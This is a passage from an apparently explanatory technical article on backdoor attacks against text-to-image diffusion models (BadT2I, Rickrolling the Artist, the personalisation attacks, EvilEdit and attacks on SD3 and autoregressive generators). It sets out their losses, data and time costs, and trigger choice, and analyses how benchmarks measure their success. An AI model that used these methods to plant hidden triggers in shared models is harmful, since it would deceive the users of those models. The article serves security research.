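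They trained a second model to replace motorbikes with bicycles. They chose pictures with "motorbike" or "motorcycle" in the caption for the motorbike set, and pictures with "bike" or "bicycle" for the bicycle set. Because "bike" can also mean a motorcycle, some pictures in the bicycle set may have shown the wrong vehicle. Sorting pictures by their captions works best for objects with unambiguous names.

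### From puppy to kitten

CLIP's text encoder may explain how the dog-to-cat backdoor turned a puppy into a kitten without training on the word "puppy". The denoising network receives text as vectors, which CLIP learned to produce by matching captions to pictures. "Dog" and "puppy" describe similar pictures, so their vectors are probably similar. If training changes the network's response to the trigger together with "dog", it should also change the response to the trigger with "puppy". The swap replaces dog with cat but doesn't affect age, so the animal stays young. The attacker wouldn't have to teach the model that the two words are related, because the text encoder already represents them similarly.

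Tests of how far the effect extends would need to include breed names, related animals such as wolves, and prompts that imply a dog without naming one. If the effect generalises, the attacker does not have to list synonyms, but the trigger may also alter animals that the attacker meant to leave alone.

### Adding a style to any prompt

Style-Backdoor needs no special pictures. It takes an ordinary captioned picture and makes two versions of the caption, one with the trigger ($c_{tr}$) and one with a style phrase at the end ($c_{style}$):

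$$L_{\text{Bkd-Sty}} = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,c_{tr},\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{tr}) - \hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c_{style})\rVert^2\,\right]$$

$$L_{\text{Sty}} = \lambda L_{\text{Bkd-Sty}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{Reg}}$$

The regularisation loss is the same as in the patch attack, computed on general pictures with clean captions. Zhai and colleagues trained separate models with the phrases "black and white photo", "watercolor painting" and "oil painting". The style backdoor applies to every subject, whereas the object backdoor has an effect only if the prompt contains an object to replace.

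The training pictures are also less well matched to the target than in the object attack. Suppose the picture is a photograph of a harbour and the style is watercolour. The teacher's prediction depends strongly on the style phrase when the noise is heavy, but when there is little noise, the photograph is still visible and a clean network will mostly restore it whatever the caption says. The backdoored network therefore learns the style mostly from heavily noised pictures. During generation, however, the later latents already look like a watercolour, and such latents are rare in training. An attacker could use actual watercolours instead, but would have to collect them. Zhai and colleagues don't compare the two options, so it is unclear whether the mismatch weakens the backdoor.

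Using the clean model as the teacher works only if it has already learned the target style or object. Otherwise, its prediction for the target prompt is a poor training target, and the attacker has to supply pictures.

### Changing only the text encoder

An attacker can also make the two models agree at an earlier stage, before any drawing begins. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, backdoored Stable Diffusion's text encoder and left the denoising network alone. They start with two copies of the clean encoder, freeze one ($E$) and train the other ($\tilde E$) with

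$$L = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'} d\big(E(w),\tilde E(w)\big) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v\in X} d\big(E(y_t),\tilde E(v\oplus t)\big)$$

where $t$ is now the trigger and $y_t$ the target text. The distance $d$ is the negative cosine similarity, so it is lowest when the two encodings point in the same direction. The first sum keeps clean prompts $w$ where they were. The second moves triggered prompts to the place where the clean encoder puts the target text. The encoder pads every prompt to the same number of tokens, which lets the program compare the encodings of a long prompt and a short one directly.

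This training needs captions but no images, and it never runs the denoising network. Struppek and colleagues needed 100 steps, with 64 triggered captions in each, which took about 100 seconds on one V100, an older data-centre processor.

"Rickrolling the Artist" uses the loss for two kinds of target. In the target prompt attack, $y_t$ is the same fixed description for every training caption, and the model ignores what the user wrote. In the paper's main example, a prompt about boats on a lake produces pictures of the singer Rick Astley. This attack falls between producing a fixed image and swapping an object, because the attacker chooses the entire content of the picture but not its pixels.

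The target attribute attack keeps the rest of the prompt. The training program inserts the trigger character into one word of each caption and replaces that word with the attribute in the teacher's copy. The encoder learns to treat any word containing the trigger as the attribute, such as black and white. Struppek and colleagues put up to 32 backdoors into one encoder. Adding more attribute backdoors did not substantially change their measurements, but target prompt backdoors became less effective as their number grew.

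Struppek and colleagues report that control through the text encoder has limits even for objects and styles. In the target prompt attack, parts of the original prompt sometimes still affect the image. The attribute attack sometimes fails to change subjects with a very distinctive look, such as celebrities.

A backdoored encoder also works outside the generator the attacker made it for. When Struppek and colleagues put one into an image search engine without further changes, triggered queries returned pictures close to the target prompts. They also used the method as a safeguard, mapping words associated with nudity to an empty string so that the model ignored them, but phrases such as "taking a shower" could still lead to nudity indirectly.

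### A few pictures under the wrong name

Personalisation methods teach a generator one particular thing, such as a user's own dog, from a few photographs. The user pairs the photographs with an invented name like "[V] dog", and a short training run connects the two. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, turned this into an attack by supplying photographs that don't match the name. In one case they trained the model to connect the phrase "beautiful car" with pictures of a chow chow.

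The personalisation attack by Huang and colleagues uses no teacher model. Its loss compares the model's predictions with the noise added to the images, and the target comes from the attacker's own pictures, as in a patch backdoor. But the model learns the object rather than a fixed arrangement of pixels, so a target dog, for example, can appear in different poses and places. The target is also more specific than in BadT2I, whose object attack produces a different cat each time. Huang and colleagues think this makes personalisation more dangerous, since a picture of a specific politician can do more damage than a picture of an unspecified person.

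Huang and colleagues tested two personalisation methods, which change different parts of the model. Textual Inversion adds a new entry to the text encoder's dictionary and learns a vector for it, while the denoising network stays frozen. The attacker can register the ordinary words "beautiful car" as a single new entry. "Beautiful" and "car" on their own keep their old vectors, so a prompt without the full phrase can't activate the backdoor. Training only searches for a vector that makes the frozen network draw the target, so the network must already be able to draw something like it. The vector describes the target's appearance as well as its identity. When Huang and colleagues learned a vector for a particular drinks can and put it in front of "car", the model drew cars with a texture like the can's.

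DreamBooth trains the denoising network without changing the dictionary. Normally, the network only has to learn how "[V] dog" differs from dogs in general, but in the attack it has to learn that "[V] dog" means a particular car while "dog" still means a dog. Huang and colleagues argue that these two requirements conflict, so the model sometimes generates the car and sometimes an ordinary dog. In their tests, DreamBooth also badly disrupted the model's images of unrelated objects, which Textual Inversion hardly affected.

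They say that even one picture may be enough, but their main experiments used four to six. In a further test they used six pictures each time, with one to six showing the target dog and the rest showing ordinary cars. With Textual Inversion and the trigger "[V] car", the dog appeared in 1 per cent of generated pictures when one training picture showed it, 75 per cent with three and 98 per cent with five. Because the cars contradicted the target, this test shows how mixed examples weaken the backdoor, not how well a single consistent picture would work.

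### Editing the weights directly

EvilEdit needs neither pictures nor a training run. It acts between the text encoder and the rest of the denoising network, in the cross-attention layers, where one matrix turns the text vectors into keys and another turns them into values. Wang and colleagues observed that prompts with similar keys and values produce similar pictures. They therefore change these matrices so that the trigger's vector gives the same keys and values as the target's. For each matrix $W$ they solve

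$$W^* = \arg\min_{W^*}\,\lVert W^*c_{tr} - Wc_{ta}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W^*-W\rVert_F^2$$

where $c_{tr}$ and $c_{ta}$ are the text vectors of the trigger and the target. The first term aligns the two, and the second adds up the squared changes to all the entries of the matrix. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the one in BadT2I.) The expression is quadratic in $W^*$, so one can set its derivative to zero and calculate the minimum directly. For a trigger with a single vector, the result is

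$$W^* = W + \frac{W(c_{ta}-c_{tr})\,c_{tr}^{T}}{\lVert c_{tr}\rVert^2+\lambda}$$

Applied to the trigger with a small $\lambda$, the new matrix gives almost exactly $Wc_{ta}$, the clean model's keys or values for the target. For any other word, with vector $u$, the output changes by

$$W(c_{ta}-c_{tr})\,\frac{c_{tr}\cdot u}{\lVert c_{tr}\rVert^2+\lambda}$$

The size of this unwanted change depends on how much the word's vector overlaps with the trigger's. A word whose vector is at right angles to the trigger's doesn't change. If the dot product of the two vectors is half of $\lVert c_{tr}\rVert^2$, the word receives about half of the shift meant for the trigger. This is a problem for a trigger such as "beautiful cat", whose vectors are likely to overlap with those of "cat". Redirecting the phrase to "zebra" could also change the images generated for "cat" alone.

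Wang and colleagues use a protected whitelist, a set of words whose keys and values the edit must preserve. They put the individual words of the trigger phrase on it, so that "beautiful" and "cat" keep their meanings and only the meaning of the combination changes. The edit alters 2.2 per cent of the model's parameters, whereas in BadT2I the attacker updates the entire denoising network.

A variant, EvilEdit<sub>VTA</sub>, accepts a picture as the target. It uses Textual Inversion to find a text vector for what the picture shows, then aligns the trigger with that vector. This again requires a picture and some optimisation, so the claim that EvilEdit uses no data and no training applies only to targets the attacker can put into words.

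*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes SemBD, a later attack that edits the same key and value matrices by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. SemBD is triggered by prompts whose meaning falls within a certain range, instead of by a fixed string of text.

### Data and time

The methods differ more in the resources they need for training than in the kinds of images they produce. The figures in the table come from each attack's own paper, except where the table names Lin and colleagues' benchmark.

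| Method | Part that changes | What the attacker supplies | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-Backdoor | Denoising network | 500 captioned pictures | 8,000 steps of 16 examples; about 13,900 seconds in the benchmark |
| Style-Backdoor | Denoising network | General captioned pictures | 8,000 steps of 16 examples |
| Rickrolling the Artist | Text encoder | Captions | About 100 seconds for 100 steps |
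| Textual Inversion attack | Dictionary entry and its vector | 4 to 6 pictures | 2,000 steps of 4 examples |
| DreamBooth attack | Denoising network | 4 to 6 pictures | 300 steps of 2 examples |
| EvilEdit | Key and value matrices | Trigger and target phrases | About 17 seconds in the benchmark |

Lin and colleagues ran both Object-Backdoor and EvilEdit in their benchmark, so their times offer the fairest comparison. Object-Backdoor took nearly four hours, about 800 times as long as EvilEdit's 17 seconds. Wang and colleagues claim that the EvilEdit edit takes less than one second on a single consumer graphics card. The benchmark's longer time may include loading the model or other preparation, though this is a guess. Either time is too short to be an obstacle for an attacker.

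The benchmark's times are less useful for comparing the patch attack with the object attack. The patch attack took longer in the benchmark, although Zhai and colleagues needed far fewer steps for it than for the object attack, so the settings of each run evidently affect the time as much as the type of target does.

The time and memory needed for fine-tuning are an obstacle for backdoor attacks that train the denoising network at length, but not for EvilEdit, and hardly for an encoder attack that takes under two minutes. *STEDiff*, a paper on redundancy in backdoor attacks on diffusion models, still describes such attacks as difficult because fine-tuning usually takes substantial time and memory.

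These shortcuts depend on a target that the clean model can already draw, and they don't carry over easily to a patch. For example, an attacker might use Textual Inversion to find a vector for an emblem and then align a trigger with that vector. The model would probably draw the emblem somewhere, perhaps on a wall or a shirt. But the vector wouldn't reliably confine the emblem to the same 256 latent positions in the upper left corner while the rest of the picture followed the prompt.

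## How reliably each level works

With BadT2I's methods, the patch appears in a larger share of triggered pictures than the swapped object or the imposed style does. Zhai and colleagues found this in 2023, and Lin and colleagues found it again in 2025 using a different way of counting successes. The counting method matters because a patch is easier to check than an object or a style. A program can compare the patch with the attacker's original, but a person or a classifier has to judge whether a blurred animal is a cat or a picture counts as a watercolour.

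### Classifiers that count successes

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images in which the target appears. Zhai and colleagues measured it by training a separate image classifier for each kind of target, each on different data.

For the patch, a small standard network, ResNet-18, learned to tell 10,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, from copies with the patch added. Its accuracy was over 95 per cent. For the swapped object, the larger ResNet-50 learned to tell COCO photographs containing the original object, such as a dog, from those containing its replacement, with over 90 per cent accuracy. For the styles, another ResNet-18 learned to tell apart pictures that the clean model generated from COCO captions with and without the style phrase, again with over 95 per cent accuracy.

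The style classifier was trained on generated pictures, like the ones it later classified. The object classifier was trained only on photographs, so its accuracy may differ on generated animals. It also had only two labels, dog and cat, so it assigned one of them even when a picture showed both animals or an indistinct creature.

The style classifier's accuracy also gives an idea of how well the clean model draws these styles. The classifier's training labels came from the prompts, so a picture counted as a watercolour if its prompt had asked for one. The classifier could therefore reach 95 per cent only if the style phrase visibly changed nearly every picture. A style backdoor copies the clean model's response to that phrase, so if the backdoor works much less often than the phrase does, something other than the clean model's drawing ability is limiting it.

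### Exactness, meaning and picture quality

For a patch, ASR leaves out how exact the copy is. Zhai and colleagues generated pictures from 1,000 triggered captions and calculated the mean squared error (MSE) between the upper left corner and the intended patch:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i-p_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ are the $N$ pixel values of the patch and $g_i$ those of the generated corner. The average over many pictures includes errors from both inexact and missing patches. Lin and colleagues measured an average of 0.0087 for BadT2I's patch. Suppose that a corner with no patch has an error of 0.15. If 0.4 per cent of pictures lack the patch, they add only 0.0006 to the average, so nearly all of the 0.0087 comes from patches that are present but slightly wrong. If one picture in ten lacked the patch, the missing patches alone would add 0.015.

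There is no single correct cat, so MSE doesn't work for objects, or for styles. Both papers use a CLIP score instead. CLIP turns a picture and a text into vectors of the same length, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. For each triggered picture $I$, Zhai and colleagues calculate

$$\cos\big(\text{CLIP}(I),\text{CLIP}(x_{\text{target}})\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(\text{CLIP}(I),\text{CLIP}(x_{\text{benign}})\big)$$

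where $x_{\text{target}}$ is the target prompt and $x_{\text{benign}}$ the prompt without the trigger. A working backdoor raises the score for the target prompt and lowers the score for the original. But the two prompts differ by a single word when "dog" becomes "cat", so a small change in score can correspond to a completely different animal. To give the numbers a scale, Zhai and colleagues also scored pictures that the clean model drew directly from the target prompt, and treated this as the ideal value. (Lin and colleagues report a "Benign CLIP Score" too, but they use it to assess the model on clean data, so it is a different measurement with nearly the same name.)

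The remaining measures concern the model's pictures for clean prompts. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception turns every picture into a vector of features, and one calculates the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the vectors in each set:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

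The subscripts stand for real and generated images. Zhai and colleagues used 10,000 COCO captions. FID depends on the captions, the number of pictures and the real photographs used for comparison, so BackdoorDM's values of about 18 to 21 don't show that its models were worse than BadT2I's, which scored about 13. FID also misses rare faults. A patch that appeared in one clean picture out of a hundred would hardly change it.

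LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two individual pictures. A trained network processes both, and the score adds up weighted differences between the network's internal features for each, so pictures that look alike to people should score low even when their pixels differ. Lin and colleagues list it with FID as a measure of consistency on clean prompts. If a clean and a backdoored model start from the same prompt and the same noise, a low LPIPS means the backdoor has left that picture almost unchanged.

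### Asking GPT-4o

Lin and colleagues object that training a new classifier for each target is slow and inflexible. EvilEdit used a ready-made classifier, whose fixed classes are often too broad or too narrow for the target. Lin and colleagues also note that neither approach checks the rest of the picture. They instead use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images.

For each triggered picture, GPT-4o writes and answers one yes-or-no question about the target, such as whether the image contains any cat. The ASR is the share of pictures that get a yes. GPT-4o then lists the prompt's other details and writes and answers a question about each. The preservation success rate (PSR) is the share of these answers that are yes. A similar procedure on clean prompts gives an accuracy score, ACC. In the benchmark's worked example, a picture shows a furry cat and an orange suitcase, but the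 cat isn't in the suitcase as the prompt specified, so four of five answers are yes and ACC is 80 per cent.

The list of items depends on the kind of backdoor. The instructions to GPT-4o use the example "Three black dogs running on the beach". For a patch backdoor, the items are a dog, three dogs, three black dogs and a beach. For a style backdoor, the list omits the colour. For a backdoor that replaces dogs, the list contains only the beach, because the other items all describe the object that the attacker wants to remove.

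This makes PSR more lenient towards object backdoors. An object backdoor could turn three running dogs into one sleeping cat and still score 100 per cent as long as there was a beach. A picture with a patch and only two black dogs would score 50 per cent, since it would fail both questions that mention three. The patch question is also incomplete, because GPT-4o only has to decide whether the patch appears, without checking whether it is in the right corner or how exact the copy is.

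PSR also doesn't account for errors the model makes without a trigger. Lin and colleagues' patch model had an ACC of 84.5 per cent on clean prompts, so about a seventh of the requested content was already missing. Its PSR on triggered prompts was higher, at 89.7 per cent. A backdoor is unlikely to make a model follow prompts better, so a more plausible explanation is that the prompts or GPT-4o's questions differed between the two tests. Differences of about five points in these scores are therefore too small to support a conclusion.

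Measured success rates also depend on whether a model or a person judges the pictures. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) backdoored a different type of generator and used Google's Gemini 2.5 to look for the target in its pictures. Gemini was over 99 per cent accurate in a check on 100 held-out samples per category. They also collected 48,000 human ratings of the generated pictures. The two sets of success rates correlated strongly, at 0.876, but differed by as much as 19 points for some targets. In one test, Gemini found McDonald's branding in 42.0 per cent of pictures, while people clearly recognised it in 22.7 per cent. Part of the difference arose because Braun and colleagues counted only the top rating on a four-point scale. Still, a ten-point gap between two targets could disappear with another judge, though a 50-point gap probably wouldn't.

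### BadT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Zhai and colleagues tested eight targets, each in its own model. The clean model's FID was 12.97. The corrected column in the table below contains estimates, which are explained after the table.

| Target | ASR (%) | ASR corrected for classifier error (%) | FID on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch: landscape | 97.8 | over 100 | 13.00 |
| Patch: letter M | 98.8 | over 100 | 13.44 |
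| Patch: line-drawn face | 88.5 | 93 | 13.30 |
| Object: dog to cat | 65.8 | 70 | 12.75 |
| Object: motorbike to bicycle | 73.0 | 79 | 12.95 |
| Style: black and white photo | 75.7 | 79 | 13.16 |
| Style: watercolour painting | 60.1 | 61 | 13.25 |
| Style: oil painting | 64.9 | 67 | 13.16 |

The object classifier was the least accurate of the three, so it is worth asking whether its mistakes could account for the lower scores. Suppose that it is right 90 per cent of the time for dogs and for cats alike. If the true share of cats is $p$, it will report a share of

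$$0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.1+0.8\,p$$

Setting this equal to 0.658 gives $p = 0.6975$, or about 70 per cent. The correction adds about four percentage points, much less than the 32-point gap to the landscape patch.

If the patch classifier were 95 per cent accurate, the same calculation would give impossible values for two of the patches. Its accuracy on the generated pictures must therefore have been higher, which is consistent with Zhai and colleagues' description of it as over 95 per cent.

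The classifier's errors may not be symmetric, however. In the worst case, every error is a cat mistaken for a dog. If the test set contained equal numbers of cats and dogs, the classifier could then miss up to 20 per cent of cats, and the true success rate of the dog-to-cat swap could be 82 per cent. On the same assumption, the motorbike swap would reach 91 per cent, slightly more than the uncorrected score of the face patch. The classifier would have to miss a third of all cats for the dog-to-cat swap to match the landscape, which is possible only if it was much worse on generated pictures than on photographs. Nothing suggests that it was that bad, but Zhai and colleagues don't report a check.

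So classifier error probably doesn't explain the gap between patches and the other two levels. It could easily change the order of objects and styles, because their scores overlap. Black and white did best among the styles, perhaps because a picture either has colour or doesn't, whereas it can look more or less like a watercolour.

The pattern is reversed for FID, where the object backdoors have the lowest values and two of the patches have the highest, though every model is within half a point of the clean one. The object models score slightly better than the clean model, which probably reflects chance or the extra training rather than a noticeable improvement.

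Zhai and colleagues also trained one model on all three backdoors in the same run, which provides a useful check on the differences between levels. The cat appeared in 61.8 per cent of the pictures with its trigger and the black and white style in 72.9 per cent, compared with 98.1 per cent for the patch. The object and style scores were three or four points lower than in the separate models. The gap between levels remained even though the object and style backdoors each got 4.5 times as much of the training as the patch. The model's FID was 13.49, but this combined figure doesn't show which backdoor did the most damage.

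### The same attacks in BackdoorDM

Lin and colleagues tested BadT2I's three attacks alongside others, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows their ASR and PSR in per cent for two versions of Stable Diffusion.

| Target | Attack | ASR, version 1.5 | PSR, version 1.5 | ASR, version 2.0 | PSR, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | BadT2I | 99.6 | 89.7 | 67.7 (doubtful) | 67.1 (doubtful) |
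| Style | BadT2I | 91.3 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| Style | Rickrolling the Artist | 96.3 | 65.9 | 95.5 | 62.9 |
| Object | BadT2I | 40.3 | 82.2 | 8.3 | 92.0 |
| Object | EvilEdit | 61.1 | 85.3 | 52.6 | 76.6 |
| Object | Textual Inversion | 88.7 | 30.3 | 67.7 | 67.1 |
| Object | DreamBooth | 51.3 | 60.2 | 4.4 | 63.9 |
| Object | Rickrolling the Artist | 96.8 | 5.5 | 83.7 | 8.5 |

On version 1.5, BadT2I's patch again did best and its object swap did worst. Lin and colleagues caution that most of their scores can be compared only within one type of target. The different question lists for PSR are one good reason for this.

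The object rows also vary widely, from 40.3 to 96.8 per cent, a range almost as wide as the gap between BadT2I's patch and its object swap. The 40.3 per cent is therefore a result for one training method and does not show that object backdoors in general work less than half the time.

ASR and PSR have to be read together, because an attack can score well on one by failing at the other. With the target prompt attack from *Rickrolling the Artist*, nearly every picture contains the target object and almost nothing from the original prompt. The benchmark counts this as object replacement, though the attack replaces the whole scene. An attack that does nothing scores well on PSR because it leaves the picture as it was. BadT2I's object swap has its highest PSR, 92.0 per cent, on version 2.0, where it hardly works.

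The PSR of 82.2 per cent on version 1.5 is hard to interpret because about 60 per cent of the triggered pictures contained no cat. If the PSR is an average over all triggered pictures, it mostly describes failed attacks. With the patch attack, almost every triggered picture contained the patch, so the figure of 89.7 per cent fairly describes how much of the other content those pictures keep. Among the object attacks on version 1.5, EvilEdit has the best combination, with a cat or other target in 61.1 per cent of pictures and most of the remaining content intact.

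The style attacks differ in a similar way. The Rickrolling attack succeeds slightly more often than BadT2I's (96.3 against 91.3 per cent), but its PSR is about 25 points lower. An attacker who wants the style to be the only noticeable change would probably choose BadT2I's method.

The two papers disagree about objects and styles. Zhai and colleagues report that the dog-to-cat swap succeeded in 65.8 per cent of pictures, whereas Lin and colleagues report 40.3 per cent for the object attack. For styles, Lin and colleagues report the higher figure, 91.3 per cent, against a best result of 75.7 per cent in Zhai and colleagues' paper. Symmetric classifier error can't explain the gap in the object scores, because a 90 per cent accurate classifier would have reported only 42 per cent if the true rate were 40.3. The model version, the training run, the prompts and the judge all changed between the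 papers, and any of them might be responsible. Zhai and colleagues' classifier had to choose between dog and cat, which could explain part of the gap, because it would count some malformed animals as cats, while GPT-4o, which Lin and colleagues used, could answer that there was no cat.

The patch is the only backdoor with nearly the same score in both papers, so the finding that patches succeed most often with BadT2I's methods is fairly secure. Object backdoors had the lowest FID on clean prompts in both papers. The finding that styles work better than objects comes mainly from the benchmark.

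Neither paper's main scores measure how often the target appears when it shouldn't. Braun and colleagues measured this directly and found the target in up to 3.2 per cent of pictures from clean prompts. At that rate, a visible patch would soon attract attention, because a landscape in the corner of an unrelated picture clearly doesn't belong there, while an extra cat would be much easier to overlook.

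### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Lin and colleagues repeated the text-triggered attacks on version 2.0 and conclude that it is generally harder to attack. They suggest this may be because it has stronger generative ability and more diverse training data. The object attacks support the conclusion. BadT2I's success rate at swapping objects fell from 40.3 to 8.3 per cent and DreamBooth's from 51.3 to 4.4, while EvilEdit's fell by less than ten points. The success rates of the style attacks barely changed.

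The patch appears to have fallen from 99.6 to 67.7 per cent, but this figure is probably wrong. In the February 2025 version of the benchmark, the patch row for Stable Diffusion 2.0 has exactly the same ASR and PSR as the Textual Inversion row, 67.7 and 67.09. Two unrelated attacks are very unlikely to agree to the last digit on both measures, and a copying error seems the best explanation. The numbers also make more sense for Textual Inversion. On version 1.5 its target tended to displace the rest of the scene, so a lower ASR should go with a higher PSR, as it does here. A patch that covers a sixteenth of the picture has no obvious reason to remove a third of the prompt's content. (The EvilEdit row has a coincidence as well, with 76.6 for both ACC and PSR.)

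Without this row, the benchmark has no usable result for a patch on version 2.0. The true figure could be close to the version 1.5 figure, as the style score is, or much lower.

It is also unclear why the same object attack works less well on version 2.0, where its success rate fell from 40.3 to 8.3 per cent. The attack's settings may suit the model it was developed on, and a longer training run or a different learning rate might restore much of the lost success. The fall therefore doesn't establish that the newer model is inherently more resistant to object backdoors.

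The reliability of fixed-image backdoors, whose target is also an exact set of pixels, varies even more with the test setup. Lin and colleagues tested BadDiffusion, which puts its trigger in the starting noise, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures. With half of the training data poisoned, the generated image matched the intended one almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.0000045. On CelebA-HQ, a set of larger face pictures, the error was 0.26 with the same poisoning ratio but a different trigger. Lin and colleagues suggest that the larger pictures may need more training.

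The sampler, the procedure that turns the network's noise predictions into denoising steps, can affect a backdoor's reliability as much as the model does. When Lin and colleagues replaced BadDiffusion's usual sampler with DDIM, a common faster one, the attack's error rose to 0.36. TrojDiff, another attack of this kind, stayed at 0.07 with either sampler. BadT2I's patch should be less sensitive to the choice of sampler, because its training uses the ordinary denoising loss and adds nothing to the starting noise, but this is inferred rather than measured.

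### Newer generators

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2022. Later generators often use several text encoders and replace the U-Net with a transformer. A short search found no tests of a fixed patch on SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX or an autoregressive generator. Researchers have tested object and style backdoors on some of these models.

In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) attacked Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which reads each prompt with three text encoders. Two are versions of CLIP (CLIP-L and CLIP-G), and the third is T5-XXL, a much larger language model. They backdoored each encoder separately with the Rickrolling method, then tested every combination of clean and backdoored encoders. The trigger was a Cyrillic "о" in place of the Latin letter.

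The backdoors could replace the whole prompt, swap a dog for something else such as a cat or a cup, impose a style, or change an action. For the action backdoor, the trigger was in the word "pointing", and the target was an action in which the two objects touched. Fine-tuned CLIP classifiers evaluated the object and style backdoors, and a visual question-answering model evaluated the other two.

With all three encoders backdoored, the object and style attacks succeeded every time, the whole-prompt attack in 97.8 per cent of cases and the action attack in 76 per cent. Backdooring CLIP-G alone was enough for a 100 per cent success rate on objects, and backdooring the two CLIP encoders matched the full attack for styles and actions. The whole-prompt attack succeeded in only 70 per cent of cases with the two CLIP encoders, so the attacker needed to backdoor T5-XXL as well.

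Chen and colleagues then trained only low-rank adapters, small matrices that modify an encoder without changing its original weights. This cut the trained parameters to at most 0.2 per cent of the encoders' total. Success rates stayed almost the same, at 99 to 100 per cent for prompts, objects and styles and 77 per cent for actions. FID on clean prompts stayed within about half a point of the clean model's 24.46.

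These results are clearly better than the benchmark's for BadT2I's object swap, but the tests were easier in some respects. Chen and colleagues did not measure anything equivalent to PSR, so a picture with the right object and the wrong scene could count as a success. The style tests used 50 captions, so a style with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. Chen and colleagues also mention TWIST, an earlier attack by another group, which turned a dog into a cat on FLUX by changing only one of the model's two encoders.

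Braun and colleagues studied LIQUID and Janus-Pro, which are autoregressive models rather than diffusion models. These models produce a picture as a sequence of tokens, each predicted from those before it, as a language model produces text. Braun and colleagues describe their attack as the first backdoor for autoregressive image generation. In one version, they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 captioned pictures, of which 100 contained a rainbow flag, an anarchy symbol or an invented pear logo. In another, they controlled the training and used a clean teacher model. The targets in that version included McDonald's branding and smoking.

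Gemini detected the targets in 25.6 to 86.0 per cent of triggered pictures. The pear logo was the least reliable of the three poisoned targets, at 34 to 41 per cent, compared with 62 to 86 per cent for the rainbow flag. The image model was probably already familiar with the flag but not the logo.

These logos fall between a patch and an object. The design is always the same, as with a patch, but the model has to place it on a poster or another suitable surface, so its position, size and lighting vary. Their lower success rates suggest that a constant design isn't enough to make a target reliable and that a constant position may matter too, but this is tentative because the model, the training and the amount of poisoned data all differ from BadT2I's. In an autoregressive generator, a patch fixed in the corner would correspond to roughly the same tokens at the same positions in every picture,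 which should be easy to learn.

### Why the patch succeeds more often

One explanation for the gap is that diffusion models learn pixel information faster than semantic information, as Zhai and colleagues concluded. But when they continued training the object and style backdoors to 16,000 steps, the CLIP scores levelled off at about 8,000. If these backdoors were only slower to learn, the second 8,000 steps should have brought them closer to their goal, so something else must also stop them from succeeding every time.

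Lin and colleagues propose that a target is easier to plant when it doesn't conflict with the prompt. If the prompt asks for a dog, putting an emblem in the corner or making the image black and white doesn't contradict it, but replacing the dog with a cat does. In BadT2I's object attack, the word "dog" stays in the triggered prompt, so the trigger has to overcome the word's keys and values, which still reach the cross-attention layers.

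The way the attack is trained may make this worse, because its triggered examples are all noisy pictures of cats. If the first steps of generation happen to produce the outline of a dog, the triggered training hasn't covered that case, and the rest of the network's training leads it to finish the dog. The attack would then either succeed completely or fail completely in each picture, and more training of the same kind couldn't remove the failures. Neither paper tests this explanation, but it fits the levelling-off.

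The benchmark's results fit the conflict explanation, since BadT2I's patch and style attacks both exceed 90 per cent on version 1.5 while its object attack reaches 40 per cent. BadT2I's original results don't fit it, because styles did no better than objects even though they contradict nothing. At least one of the two sets of measurements must be misleading about styles, and whether the conflict explanation holds depends on which one.

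The results for Stable Diffusion 3 also support this. An encoder attack removes the conflict before the text reaches the image model. When Chen and colleagues backdoored all three encoders, object swaps worked as reliably as style changes. When they left T5-XXL clean, it still passed on the user's original request, and the success rate of the attack that replaces the whole prompt fell from about 98 to 70 per cent.

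The object swap seems to be an exception, because it needed only CLIP-G to be backdoored while two clean encoders still processed the user's prompt. But in that test the Cyrillic letter was inside the word "dog", so the clean encoders didn't receive the ordinary word either and may have done little to counteract the backdoor. BadT2I puts its trigger in front of the prompt and leaves the word intact.

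Conflict therefore seems to explain the low object scores better than learning speed does, at least for attacks on the denoising network. It is a weaker explanation for the patch's lead over styles, which more likely arises because the patch is the same every time.

Comparing other kinds of target could separate the two influences. A backdoor that adds a zebra has a variable target that doesn't contradict the prompt, while a fixed-image backdoor has a constant target that contradicts all of it. The benchmark doesn't yet allow this comparison, because it has no scores for added objects and only MSE for fixed images.

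A fairer test would also use the same training method for both attacks. It would train the black and white style with the patch attack's loss, on black and white copies of the same photographs, for the same number of steps. If the style attack still worked less reliably than the patch attack, the difference would have to come from the target. If it worked equally well, much of the patch's apparent advantage would be due to how BadT2I trains it.

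## How text triggers are chosen

The training methods described so far put few limits on the trigger, because it enters the losses only through the prompt's text vectors. Struppek and colleagues state that virtually any character or token can be used as one. The choice mainly affects how often the backdoor is activated by accident and whether anyone notices the trigger.

A text trigger must still distinguish a triggered prompt from a clean one after the tokeniser has cut the prompt into tokens. For example, Stable Diffusion's tokeniser converts text to lower case, so capital letters can't work as a trigger. The trigger should not change the prompt's meaning, because that would change the rest of the picture too. Ordinary users should rarely type it, and it shouldn't seem strange to a person who reads the prompt. These last two requirements conflict, since a string that nobody types by accident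 usually looks strange.

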